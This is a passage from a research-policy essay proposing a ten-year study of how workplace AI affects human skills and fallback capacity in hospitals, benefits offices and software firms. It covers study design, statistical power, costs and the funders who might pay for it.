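The 2020 terms on publication are a good start. The partner should be able to request changes only to protect personal or confidential information, and only within a fixed period, say 30 days. After that, the researchers may publish. An outside arbitrator should settle disputes over what is confidential. Both sides should also agree in advance which figures researchers may print in ordinary units. The 2020 team had planned to report how many minutes a day people spent on the platforms, but Meta considered this sensitive business information and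 released only relative figures. The researchers should decide the order of the papers.

When it signs the agreement, each partner should list the data it holds, and it should update the list every year so that researchers don't have to guess what to ask for. If a partner's software classifies conversations or cases, the list should include the definitions of the categories and every revision to them.

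The provider should tell a named person on the research team about each new model version, altered default or new restriction, giving the date and a short description. It should do so before the change if possible and within a week otherwise. The sudden suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed that advance notice isn't always possible. Researchers shouldn't rely on notices alone, so they can also run the same twenty test files through the office's system every week and look for unexplained changes in the drafts. They should not tell the provider which offices they will test or when, so that it can't improve its product for the tests.

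Over ten years an office will probably change vendors at least once. The company that He and colleagues studied dropped the coding tool Cursor in February 2026, after most developers had moved to Claude Code. Of the two tools, only Claude Code logged spending in dollars, so the researchers' spending figures leave out Cursor. The employer should therefore agree to require the same basic summary from every future vendor, such as the number of sessions and the share of each type of task that staff delegate. It should also keep the old system running alongside the new one for a few weeks, so that researchers can compare the two on the same files.

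Caseworkers won't take a test honestly if a bad score could keep them from being promoted. The employer should receive only averages for groups of at least ten, and should promise not to use the research for appraisal, pay or dismissal. The promise is stronger if the staff's union or works council also signs it and can enforce it. German works councils already have a say over technology that can monitor employees' performance. As in aviation, a gatekeeper could be the only person able to link scores to names, and could tell caseworkers their own results on request.

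A custodian that neither sells AI nor employs the participants should hold the data, perhaps a national statistics office or a university archive. It should store the key that links names to records separately and keep it until the last planned paper is out, with a fixed date for destroying it. In the study of political ads, the team had already cut the links to users' accounts to protect their privacy when it discovered that it had attached the wrong ad information to the Instagram data, so it could correct the data for only 13% of the Instagram participants. Other researchers should also be able to rerun analyses inside the custodian's secure system. He et al. have published their code, but nobody else can use the company's data.

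A partner that wants to leave should give a year's notice, which leaves time for one last round of tests. The custodian should keep the data it has already collected so that a company could not remove an unwelcome result by leaving before publication, but individual participants should still be able to withdraw their own data. The agreement should also bind whoever takes over the office or buys the firm. If an office leaves because it has given up AI, researchers should try to keep testing its staff for another two years to measure recovery, even if they have to pay for the staff's time.

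## A worked design for a ten-year program

The design below illustrates what a research team could do in ten years if it had signed agreements like these with 12 hospitals, 30 benefits offices and 12 software firms. Nobody has carried it out. The schedule, the thresholds and most of the prices are assumptions, but the sample sizes follow from published detection rates.

The team follows about 1,000 people: 8 endoscopists at each hospital, 20 caseworkers at each benefits office and 25 developers at each firm. Hospitals have years of data on detection rates, though each has few doctors. Benefits offices have no such record, but one ministry can decide when each office gets its AI. Software firms adopt new systems early, so problems may appear there first. AIR plans only to observe families in its century study, whereas this team influences when people get AI and sometimes takes it away.

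### Baseline and regular tests

The team starts measuring at least a year before a site gets the AI. Many sites will already use AI for something, so the team picks a function that people there still perform by hand, such as recovering overpaid benefits. It leaves sites that already use AI for that function out of the main comparison, though they can still take part in drills. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) calls this exclusion standard practice, because researchers never observe how such sites would have developed without the treatment.

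| | Every quarter (about 30 minutes per person) | Every year (about half a day per person) |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted performance | Caseworkers write one letter and look for a planted error in another. Developers fix a fault in a short program. Hospitals report detection on days when the AI is off. | Caseworkers handle eight files, two of them unusual. Developers repair and review a larger program. Doctors look for growths in recorded examinations. |
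| Delegated share | Usage logs, by type of task | A day of observation at each site to check what the logs mean |
| Staffing | How many people did the whole task by hand in the past three months | Hires, departures, and who could teach a newcomer |
| Training | Hours of practice without AI | What the training course covers and who attended |
| Fallback | Any outages, and how the site coped | A timed drill without AI |

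Hospitals choose the AI-off days by lottery, so that doctors can't save easier patients for those days. Graders score the letters and programs without knowing who produced them or in which year.

Testing people without AI also gives them practice, which could preserve the skill the team is trying to measure. A randomly chosen 25% of the caseworkers and developers therefore skip the quarterly tests. If they do worse than their colleagues on the annual test, the quarterly tests have probably protected the others' skills.

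The team reports results for newcomers separately. Natali (2025) distinguishes deskilling from "upskilling inhibition", in which heavy reliance on AI keeps people, especially trainees, from acquiring a skill at all. Upskilling inhibition needs a different remedy, because a refresher course can't restore a skill that people never learned. In half of the offices, again chosen by lottery, new caseworkers spend their first six months writing letters without AI. Comparing them with newcomers in the other offices shows the effect of those months, even after every office has the system.

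### Drills without AI

In an AI-free drill, a unit does its real work for a fixed time with the AI switched off. US hospitals already prepare for computer failures. According to the Journal of AHIMA's *Building EHR Resilience*, from 2026 they must attest that they have completed the SAFER assessments, federal checklists for electronic health records, one of which covers contingency planning. The trade publication DHI describes a 48-hour simulated outage at Suncoast Health to prepare for cyberattacks. An AI-free drill can be much narrower because the records, phones and printers keep working.

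Once a year, a unit of about ten people at each site works for one day without AI. The staff know the week but not the day. Beforehand, the manager predicts in writing how much work the unit will finish. The research team then records how long the first correct piece of work takes, how many more follow, how many errors they contain and whom people ask for help. It also checks whether anyone used AI on a phone.

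Suppose a unit normally decides 200 claims a day, its manager predicts 180 for the drill, and it decides 120, leaving a backlog of 80. If the unit can clear 10 more claims a day than arrive, it needs eight working days to catch up. The ministry can also use the gap between 180 and 120 to correct other managers' predictions.

One day is too short to measure recovery, so in years 6 and 9 the team asks for volunteers at ten offices and picks two at each by lottery to work without AI for six months. The other volunteers keep the AI and serve as the comparison group. Both groups take a short test every month. At the invented learning rate from the earlier examples, the caseworkers without AI would make up about 45% of their shortfall in six months. That much recovery is enough to estimate how long a full recovery would take, at least for people willing to work without AI.

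### Staggered adoption as a comparison

In *staggered adoption*, sites start using the AI at different times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. The ministry draws lots to set the order, because offices that volunteer to go first probably differ from the rest. A trial that randomizes the order this way is also called a *stepped wedge* trial.

| Years | Offices with AI | Offices still without | What the comparison can show |
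|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | Baseline only |
| 2–3 | 10 | 20 | The first two years of AI in the first group |
| 4–5 | 20 | 10 | Years three and four in the first group, and the first two years in the second |
| 6–10 | 30 | 0 | Nothing about AI against no AI |

The last row is the main weakness of the design. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) works through a small version, in which three regions start a treatment in the second, third and fourth of four periods. The first region has two untreated regions for comparison in period 2 and one in period 3. In period 4 no untreated region is left, so nobody can estimate any effect. In the benefits offices, researchers would collect data until year 10 but could estimate the effect of only up to four years of AI, not nine. A site that never adopts would extend the comparison, but a site still without AI after ten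 years would probably be unusual.

Researchers also cannot return an office to the comparison group if it stops using AI. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) notes that staggered adoption also applies to "scarring" treatments, where a unit still counts as treated after the treatment ends because the experience had a lasting effect. An office that used AI for three years and then stopped belongs in a study of recovery, since its staff may still lack practice.

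Offices can also change before the AI arrives, for example by cancelling a training course once they know the date. The team can use offices that are still waiting as the comparison only if it assumes they don't do this. It can check by recording when each office learned its date and looking for changes in hiring and training from then on. If it finds any, it should measure the effect on training from the date of the announcement.

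From year 6, the team needs a different experiment. All 30 offices could keep their AI, with caseworkers in a randomly chosen half working without it one day a week. Comparing the two groups could show whether that much practice is enough to preserve skill, as the simulations in *The enrichment paradox* suggest. It couldn't measure the effect of nine years of AI use on skill. A ministry could act on the result, whereas by then it would be unlikely to consider removing the AI.

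A staged rollout is harder to run than it looks. Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015), in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, interviewed researchers from six health projects. One called the design "seductive" but said it needed "extreme coordination". Another team had to return its funding for a planned trial because the local health board had started a competing program. Policy changes are particularly damaging because their effect depends on how many sites have already switched, whereas in an ordinary trial they affect both groups alike. If parliament rewrites the benefit rules in year 4, researchers could mistake the resulting errors for an effect of AI.

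The hospitals follow a simpler schedule, in which six get the AI in year 2 and six in year 6. The software firms choose their own dates, which weakens comparisons between them, so these firms contribute mainly through the tests and drills.

### How many doctors the team needs

The team wants to be able to detect a fall as large as the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a change when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding one that is real. This chance is the study's *power*. For two detection rates p₁ and p₂, each period then needs

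(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

examinations, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to 5% and 80%. The result is about 820.

That number is correct only if every examination is independent of the others. But careful doctors find growths in more patients than hasty ones do, so examinations by one doctor contain less information than the same number by different doctors. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examinations per doctor and ρ is the correlation between examinations by the same doctor. If ρ is 0.02 and each doctor does 43 examinations (820 divided among Poland's 19 doctors), the factor is 1.84.

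| Design | Examinations per period | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations independent | 820 | Not relevant |
| Different doctors in each period, 43 examinations each | 1,500 | 35 per period |
| Different doctors in each period, only 19 available | 6,000 | 19 per period, about 315 examinations each |
| The same 19 doctors in both periods | 1,030 | 19, about 54 examinations each |
| The same doctors in both periods, plus an equal comparison group | 2,040 in each group | 48 in each group, 43 examinations each |

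The figure in the third row is so large because extra examinations measure each doctor more precisely without adding any doctors. With 16 or fewer doctors, no number of examinations would be enough. The result is also sensitive to the correlation ρ, which works out to about 0.027 in Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian data from before the AI was introduced. At that value, if the two periods had different doctors, no number of examinations would be enough even with 19 doctors.

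Following the same doctors removes most of this penalty, because each doctor's usual level largely cancels out. One of the experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 11.6% of examinations before the AI and 9.4% after its removal, while another went from 37.3% to 38.3%. A third was less steady, going from 14% to 28%, though on only 47 examinations in the last phase. *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design* (Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) explains that the gain depends on a second correlation, between examinations by the same doctor in different periods. The penalty disappears if this correlation equals ρ and remains in full if it is zero. The last two rows of the table assume it is 0.015.

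Including the comparison group in the last row means the study needs more doctors, because chance variation in that group's rates adds to the variation in the AI group's. The team needs the comparison group to separate the effect of AI from the effects of a bad winter or a change in patients. Each group needs 48 doctors, or 96 in total, so the design has 12 hospitals with 8 doctors each. This is a bare minimum, because the calculation doesn't allow for changes that affect all eight doctors at a hospital at once, such as a new appointment system.

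Detecting smaller effects quickly becomes unaffordable. Detecting a fall of 3 points takes about 3,400 independent examinations per period, four times as many as detecting a fall of 6 points.

The Norwegian trial shows how easily a study can end up too small. Pedersen and colleagues planned to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, with 688 examinations per phase in each of their two experience groups. By the formula above, detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 1,370 examinations per phase, which the plan reached only by combining the groups. Within each group, where the researchers placed their main questions, power was about 50%. They later raised the total to about 5,000 examinations and reported 87% power, but by the formula that figure also applies only to the combined groups, and power for each group alone is roughly 59%.

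### People who leave

If 10% of the remaining participants leave each year, a panel of 1,000 people has 900 left after one year, 590 after five and 349 after ten. Only about 33 of the 96 doctors would remain by then, too few for the comparison above.

The usual remedy is a *refreshment sample*, new participants recruited to replace those who left. Replacing 100 people a year keeps the panel at 1,000, but by the end 651 of them will have joined after the first wave. Most newcomers have no baseline from before the AI, so they can't help measure how much an individual's skill has changed over ten years, but they do show what the current staff can do. If the original members do better in the tests than randomly chosen colleagues with the same experience, people who were struggling have probably dropped out.

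The team should record why each person left the study. A caseworker who changes jobs is part of the office's turnover, and the team can offer to keep testing her. Someone who stays in the job but refuses the test may be hiding a decline. If 10% leave their jobs each year and 5% of the rest refuse to continue, only about 209 of the original 1,000 will still be in their jobs and taking the test after ten years.

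Whole sites could leave too, particularly those waiting longest for their AI. Prost and colleagues found that only one of ten completed stepped wedge trials reported losing clusters. Some teams had tried to prevent such losses with newsletters, regular meetings or payments.

### When the model changes between waves

AI models change so fast that a ten-year study could describe systems nobody uses any more. METR's early 2025 finding that AI slowed experienced developers down was in doubt within a year. A program that measured only how much AI helps would keep producing results that soon went out of date.

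A test of unassisted performance can be repeated throughout the program because it doesn't involve AI. A caseworker can write a letter from the same kind of file in 2027 and 2036, whatever her office has installed in between. This test, the delegated share, the staffing counts and the drill form a fixed core, which the team changes only if it runs the old and new versions side by side. The core takes up 20 of the 30 minutes each quarter. The other ten are for rotating modules on whatever is new, such as supervising an AI system that decides claims on its own, and the team can drop a module after a year or two.

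The team also logs the date of every change to the model, interface or default settings. Because the ministry drew lots, the three groups of offices should be similar, except for what happened while the later ones waited. If skills fall faster during the first year with AI in the group that starts in year 6 than in the group that started in year 2, the newer model is a plausible reason. The team should therefore publish an estimate for each group before averaging them.

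Sites will also want to change how they use the AI as they learn. Prost and colleagues report that researchers in a trial of health insurance in Burkina Faso adjusted their publicity campaign as more villages joined. A Scottish team instead wrote down in advance what it would do at each practice, so it wouldn't be tempted to improvise. Benefits offices should be free to improve their procedures, as long as they tell the researchers when they do.

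The program should publish interim results within six months of each annual wave, while ministries can still use them. It must keep the test files secret, because caseworkers could practice on published files and providers could train their models on them.

Some findings would still go out of date. The time AI saves, the errors in its drafts and the share of work people hand over all depend on the particular AI system. So does the level of reliance at which skills begin to decline, which should fall as models improve if Huang and Vishnoi are right. Findings about how fast people forget a task they have stopped doing, and how long they take to relearn it, should last longer because they depend more on people. Even these could lose their value if the ministry stopped sending letters. The team would then have to test something broader, such as whether staff can reach a correct decision on a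 claim and explain it.

### Withholding AI and holding drills

An office scheduled last waits five years for a system that may help its staff and claimants. Researchers usually justify such a wait by *equipoise*, meaning real uncertainty about which option is better. *Developing the ethics of implementation research in health* describes a weaker form for a tool that has already proved useful elsewhere, where real doubt remains about whether it will work in a specific setting. AI for colonoscopy probably meets that standard, because it raised detection in pooled trials but the experienced doctors in Norway found no more with it than without it.

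Prost and colleagues argue that giving everyone the treatment eventually does not make a staggered trial ethical, because without equipoise even a short wait is hard to defend. They think the strongest reasons for the design are practical and political. A ministry that can equip only ten offices at a time has to make the others wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to choose which go first. If it could equip all thirty in a year, delaying some until year 6 for research would need a much stronger justification. The team should agree beforehand to shorten the queue if AI clearly reduces wrongful refusals, even though this would lose part of the comparison.

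Drills raise a different problem, because patients and claimants bear some of the risk. ECRI's *When healthcare systems go dark* warns that hospital staff may work long hours with unfamiliar paper procedures during a digital outage. This makes errors more likely, and some patients may have to go elsewhere. An AI-free drill is much milder than an outage, but some claims will take longer and a doctor may miss a growth that the AI would have marked.

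The first drill at each site should use copies of old files. Later drills can use real work but should exclude urgent claims and high-risk patients. A second caseworker checks every refusal before it goes out, and replacement staff clear the backlog. The site's manager can switch the AI back on at any time, and the team records this as a finding. These safeguards make the drill less realistic, since a real outage comes with no extra staff. The team should record the extra staff's hours so that it can estimate how the unit would have performed without them.

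Caseworkers, developers and doctors should each consent, but asking every patient or claimant may be impractical when a whole site changes its procedures. *Design, implementation, and inferential issues associated with clinical trials* names the Ottawa Statement and the 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences as the benchmarks for who needs to consent in trials of whole sites. The Norwegian researchers obtained consent from the doctors, while patients could opt out of the registry that supplied the data. A benefits program could offer claimants the same choice. An ethics committee should decide whether an opt-out is enough for a drill.

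### What the program would cost

This budget uses unit prices, few of which come from published sources. The accounts of a long-running panel of workplaces would be the best basis. The hourly rates of $50 and $150 are what METR paid developers in its two studies. A job listing on Built In LA gives a salary of $165,000 to $200,000 for the director of AIR's century study. The Scottish trial paid each general practice $560 in advance and $24 for every patient it reviewed. All other figures in the table are assumptions.

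| Yearly cost | Basis | Low ($ million) | High ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' time for tests | 1,000 people for 5.5 hours, at $50 or $150 an hour | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Replacement staff for drills | 5,300 hours, at the same rates | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Research team | 10 people at $130,000 or 16 at $180,000, including benefits | 1.30 | 2.88 |
| Payments to sites | 54 sites, at $5,000 or $20,000 | 0.27 | 1.08 |
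| Writing and grading tests | Lump sum | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Data storage, legal work and ethics review | Lump sum | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Total | | 2.6 | 6.9 |

Over ten years this comes to between $26 million and $69 million in today's prices. The research team is the largest item, at 40% to 50% of the total. Halving the number of participants would save only 5% to 6% of the budget in payments for test time, and would make every comparison less precise. Paying the lower hourly rate may also not be worth the savings, since METR believes that it kept some developers away.

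### Results that would trigger action

A program that reports a decline every year would waste the participants' time if nobody responded. Before the first wave, the researchers, employers and unions should agree in writing how they will respond to each possible result. If they wait until the results are in, a manager who has just cut the training budget will have a reason to dismiss a bad score.

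| Result, confirmed by a repeat test within three months | Response |
|---|---|
| Detection without AI falls 6 points more in hospitals with AI than in those still waiting | Doctors do a fixed share of their examinations without AI |
| Caseworkers make at least 10 errors per 100 files without AI, up from 5 at baseline | The office introduces one AI-free day a week |
| A unit completes less than half of its normal work in a drill | The office cuts no more posts until it passes a new drill |
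| Fewer than 5 of an office's 40 caseworkers have written a complete letter by hand in the past quarter | The office restarts its training course |
| AI systems can settle appeals against the votes of all human members | The ministry restores a human majority |

The last row applies Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions. They leave the level to each field, and a human majority is only one option.

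The repeat test guards against false alarms. If each of the 54 sites has a 5% chance of a bad result by luck, two or three will have one every year. Requiring a second bad result reduces this to about one false alarm every seven years, provided that a bad result by luck in the first test doesn't make one more likely in the second. The detection threshold applies to all the hospitals together because a single hospital has too few examinations. With 8 doctors and 43 examinations each, the margin of error on a hospital's change is about 6.5 points, larger than the fall the team is looking for.

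Good results should have consequences too. If the comparison rules out a loss of more than 3 points after four years of AI, the hospitals could halve the number of AI-off days, and the team could spend the money on occupations where skills are falling.

Every response changes the conditions under study, so the team logs it as it would a change of model. If more offices reach a threshold than the ministry has trainers for, the ministry can draw lots to decide which offices get help first. The team can then measure the effect of the training by comparing the offices that have received it with those still waiting.

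## Why little of this research is funded, and who could pay for it

A program of this kind would cost $26 million to $69 million over ten years. Foundations, governments and AI companies have promised several times that amount for work on AI's risks and social effects. But their public calls for proposals mostly offer one to three years of support, and none of the main calls is specifically for research on what people or organizations can still do without AI.

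The absence of public calls is limited evidence of a funding gap, because foundations also make grants without them. Foundations rarely publish the proposals they reject, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked them for ten years of funding. The research itself does seem scarce. The OECD's *AI Work labs* (2026), which maps studies of AI and work, finds comparatively few on workers' own experience or on the organizations that adopt AI.

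### Humanity AI and the public's say over AI

In 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, Mellon and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative to give people more influence over how AI develops. The MacArthur Foundation lists the initiative's priorities as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security.

Each foundation makes its own grants toward these goals, and there is also a pooled fund. Its first grants totaled $8 million for 12 organizations, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten organizations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, for policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government, and Student Defense, for guidance to colleges that are adopting AI. The other $3 million pays for AI Civics, a project on how communities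 can have a voice in the creation and use of AI. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, leads the project, which will begin by bringing people together in libraries.

None of the published grant descriptions mentions testing anyone's skills over time, and $500,000 would pay for only four to ten weeks of the ten-year design. But even counting the $10 million Humanity AI set aside for an open call, these grants make up less than 4% of the $500 million, so they are a poor guide to everything the ten foundations support.

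Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* describes the partners' grants as investments in organizations that shift the balance of power, partly by producing evidence for public-interest arguments. On this view, research is most valuable when a community can use it to win something. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) follows the same principle. It offers $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years, but excludes work that is primarily research and doesn't advance "community leadership and action".

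A study of dependence could still qualify. For example, a caseworkers' union might want to know how well its members write letters without AI, and plan to use the results to bargain for one AI-free day a week. With a charity as lead applicant, the study would be the kind of worker-led labor project Humanity AI is looking for. The largest possible grant, spread over three years, would pay about an eighth of the worked design's lowest yearly budget each year. If costs fell in proportion to the number of sites, that would cover about 7 of the design's 54 sites.

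It is unknown whether anyone proposed such a study. Humanity AI (2026) opened the call on 10 September with a deadline of 21 October, and it doesn't seem to have announced any awards yet.

Other donors pay for the adoption of AI. fundsforNGOs' *Applications open for People-First AI Fund (United States)* (2026) describes a $50 million fund from the OpenAI Foundation for American nonprofits that use AI to improve community services, culture and public-interest media. Such a fund could create a baseline cheaply, because its managers know which organizations are about to use more AI. Setting aside 1% of the money would provide $500,000 to test staff at those organizations before they do.

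### Coefficient Giving's two calls

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, advises wealthy donors on where to give and is one of the main funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, excluded work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks. Coefficient typically prefers to start with a grant of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then considers renewing it, possibly at a larger scale.

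A research team could argue that dependence fits this call, which included research on how catastrophes might come about, because gradual disempowerment would be a global catastrophe. But fieldwork can test only the early steps in that argument, so a program officer might accept that caseworkers are losing their drafting skills and still doubt that this has major relevance to catastrophe.

The length of the grant would be a problem even if she agreed. Two years into the worked design, the first ten benefits offices would have had their AI for one year. The team would then apply for renewal with a good baseline but little evidence on whether skill had changed.

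Coefficient's other call came from its global health and wellbeing program. In *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, Mousa (2026) invited work that would improve people's health and incomes in a world that AI might reshape. She excluded work focused mainly on catastrophic risk and referred it to a separate Coefficient fund. Grants could reach $10 million and would normally last two years. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) gives the total budget as $10 million to $30 million, so a maximum grant would use at least a third.

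Mousa's examples include a quarterly tracker of AI's effects on outsourcing jobs in poorer countries, so Coefficient is evidently willing to pay for repeated measurement, at least of jobs. But she also writes that Coefficient is unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact. A study of endoscopists might have one, because missed growths harm patients and hospitals could respond by scheduling AI-free days. A study of benefits offices would be harder to justify, particularly in a rich country, although wrongful refusals do cost claimants money.

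A team studying dependence could therefore apply to either call, but it would have to present the work as research on catastrophe in one application and as a way to help patients or claimants in the other. Neither call suits a program that follows the same change from individual skills to institutions and then to society.

Coefficient has since moved staff from the governance call to finding important gaps itself. This could help an unusual proposal, which would not have to fit a published list of topics, but it could also make such a proposal harder to submit.

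The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn finances, has somewhat broader interests. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, puts its 2026 round at $20 million to $40 million. Its first priority is reducing the risk of extinction, but one track concerns avoiding concentrations of authority, and another concerns how AI can empower people with little power. A study of who can still settle a benefits appeal might fit these tracks better than a study of drafting skill.

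### Britain's systemic safety grants

The British government issued the closest thing to a suitable public call. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* argued that AI's risks depend on both the model and the systems and infrastructure around it. The institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) then invited research on how education, health, law and other parts of society might be vulnerable to advanced AI over the next two to five years. Applicants could also propose and test ways to make these systems more resilient.

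The institute, which became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, reports in *Strengthening AI Resilience* that more than 300 teams applied, so many researchers were interested in AI's wider effects. Outside reviewers shortlisted 82, and 20 teams, fewer than 7% of applicants, received up to £200,000 each for about 12 months of work. The published figures don't show how many applicants had proposed to measure skills or fallback.

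At least one of the winning projects directly studies deskilling. Caitlin Bentley of King's College London and Gordon Meadow of the company Seabot Maritime study ships that increasingly operate themselves. One of the project's two main concerns is that operators lose skill when they move from active control to passive monitoring, according to Electric & Hybrid Marine World Expo's conference listing *Augmenting human capabilities in the era of autonomous shipping* (2025). The project also examines simulated training for unexpected failures.

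Queen Mary University of London's *Claudine Tinsman* describes another project, which works with union leaders through Britain's Trades Union Congress to develop ways for front-line staff to monitor the risks of AI at work. Both projects could produce tests and contacts that a long program needs, but neither can follow changes in skill for long on a one-year grant.

AISI never intended the first grants to do that. It called them exploratory and planned to use their results to choose larger projects in a second phase. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* shows that the 20 projects were under way by mid-2025, so most should have finished by now. AISI doesn't appear to have published their collected results or opened the second phase.

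It has spent much more on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, than on systemic safety. In its first round, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *The Alignment Project* awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, while the 20 systemic safety grants can have cost at most £4 million. In February, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology promised a second alignment round that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI now says that it will probably run nothing similar to the Alignment Project in 2026, though it expects to run further academic grant programs. A team that needs funding for ten years therefore can't rely on rounds that a government has only announced.

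In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that ministers emphasized cyberattacks and biological threats, but also mentioned the resilience of public services. AISI could use part of the money to resume its work on systemic safety. A second phase of £4 million would use about 3% of the new money.

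### What funders state and what outsiders infer

Critics of AI funding often say such gaps exist because funders are impatient or indifferent. The funding calls support some parts of that explanation much better than others.

| Possible reason | What funders state | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Mission boundaries | Coefficient's governance call requires relevance to catastrophe, its health call excludes work mainly on catastrophe, and Humanity AI's open call excludes research without community action | That they would reject a well-argued proposal on dependence |
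| Short grants | AISI's ran for 12 months, Coefficient's usually start at one or two years, and Humanity AI's last up to three | That teams with ten-year plans don't apply, or cut their plans to fit |
| Slow results | Coefficient's health program wants a clear path to impact, and Anthropic wants early signals | That yearly interim results would not be enough |
| Lack of access | None of these funders gives this as a reason | That they doubt researchers can obtain company or agency records |
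| Transformative AI will arrive first | Coefficient's governance call says catastrophic harm could come soon, for example within 15 years | That they consider a ten-year study too slow |

The best-supported explanation for the lack of funding is that this research falls outside funders' missions, because funders wrote those limits into their calls for proposals. The limits are sensible, since a foundation that tries to build workers' power will achieve more if it doesn't also pay for every interesting study of work.

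Short grants don't rule out a ten-year program, since a funder can renew them, but the program would need five two-year grants in a row. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, the program has a 41% chance of reaching year 10, compared with 80% if it runs on two five-year grants. Staff also start looking for other jobs before each decision, and an office may hesitate to promise ten years of access to a team that has funding for only two.

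Slow results should be a minor obstacle to funding a program that reports every year. A drill can show within months that an office completes only half its work without AI. It takes longer to learn whether that share is falling, and why.

Access may matter more than funding calls suggest. Funders want signed agreements before they pay for a large study, but ministries want the funding secured before their lawyers spend months on an agreement. A small grant can get both sides started. Coefficient's health program offered exploratory grants of up to $100,000 for scoping studies and prototypes, and Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* provide up to $75,000 for each of about 25 projects. Either would pay for a pilot drill and a few draft agreements.

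### If transformative AI arrives first

A funder may have good reason to decline a ten-year study even if it thinks dependence on AI is a serious problem. Many people who fund work on catastrophic risk expect AI to change society within years, about as much as the industrial revolution did. If they are right, results that arrive in 2036 might describe offices, occupations and AI systems that no longer exist.

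How much this matters depends on how likely such a change is each year and on when the results arrive. In the table, the assumed chance that AI changes society too much for anyone to still use the study is either 5% or 20% a year.

| Result from the worked design | End of year | Chance that someone can still use it, at 5% a year | At 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, and drills at sites that already use AI | 1 | 95% | 80% |
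| Effect of the first two years of AI | 3 | 86% | 51% |
| Effect of four years of AI | 5 | 77% | 33% |
| Later experiments on practice and recovery | 10 | 60% | 11% |

For someone who believes the last column, the second half of the program is a poor investment, because the same money could pay for technical work that bears more directly on whether transformative AI goes well. AISI's whole first round of alignment grants cost about as much as a modest version of the ten-year design would.

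A funder could also object that nobody needs to wait for the results before acting. If practicing without AI probably protects skills, offices can introduce an AI-free day now. Ministries and hospitals also have their own reasons to find out whether they could keep operating during an outage, so a donor concerned with extinction might leave them to pay for that research.

The argument about timing applies most strongly to results that arrive late. Baselines and drills produce results early, and rapid progress could make those results more useful. If a government or a company suddenly had to switch off a dangerous system, it would help to know which public services could continue without it. But this supports a few years of baselines and drills rather than a full decade of measurement.

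Acting without evidence also has a downside. One AI-free day in a five-day week gives up about a fifth of the time the AI saves. The worked design's trial of such a day could show whether the practice is worth the lost time.

Relying on employers to pay for this research is also risky. An employer that funds a study bears the whole cost, while every similar organization can learn from the published results. It may also worry about what its supplier would learn from the study, and even public agencies have reasons to delay bad news.

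A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years can therefore reasonably refuse to pay for ten years of research, but has much less reason to refuse to pay for the first two or three. A funder who is unsure about the timing has a further reason to pay for at least the baseline, which can't be delayed. Coefficient's published reasoning doesn't rule out a ten-year program, since its example of 15 years would leave time for one to finish.

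### Anthropic's $200 million fund

The funding that best matches the program's cost comes from Anthropic, whose products the program would study. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to outside research on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. Anthropic mainly wants projects of $5 million to $30 million, so the fund could support between 7 and 40 of them. It won't directly fund anything below $1 million, partly because it found many small grants hard to manage. A ten-year program would fit the usual range at $26 million, but at $69 million it would need an exception, which Anthropic is willing to consider for well-planned projects with a large potential impact.

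Two of the fund's five priorities are close to the study of dependence. Anthropic calls existing evidence on AI in the workplace "observational and short-term", and wants experiments that randomly assign AI systems, or ways of using them, to firms or teams. It also wants to know how people can build expertise if AI takes over the tasks that juniors used to learn from. An experiment in which new caseworkers write letters without AI for their first six months would fit very well. The other three priorities are income support for people who lose their jobs, ways for workers to share in AI's profits, and public investment.

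Measurement without an intervention would be harder to fund. Anthropic favors pilots that could expand quickly, and it asks for public findings along the way because an early signal can be "worth more than an answer that arrives too late". The agenda doesn't mention testing how people perform unassisted, or whether an organization could return work to people. The "fire drill" it proposes would instead rapidly expand programs for job seekers in one state to see how those programs would cope with mass disruption.

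A research team could build its panel around an experiment such as the trial of an AI-free day. Researchers would have to repeatedly test offices with and without the AI-free day, and those without it would show how skill changes under ordinary AI use. But funding could end with the experiment, just as the panel becomes informative.

Anthropic also has a financial interest in the answers. It earns money when people use Claude, and employers may buy less of it if they learn that regular practice without AI protects skills. The company could influence the research through its choice of which studies to fund, without altering any results. For example, it could pay for good studies of retraining but none on whether its customers are able to stop using Claude.

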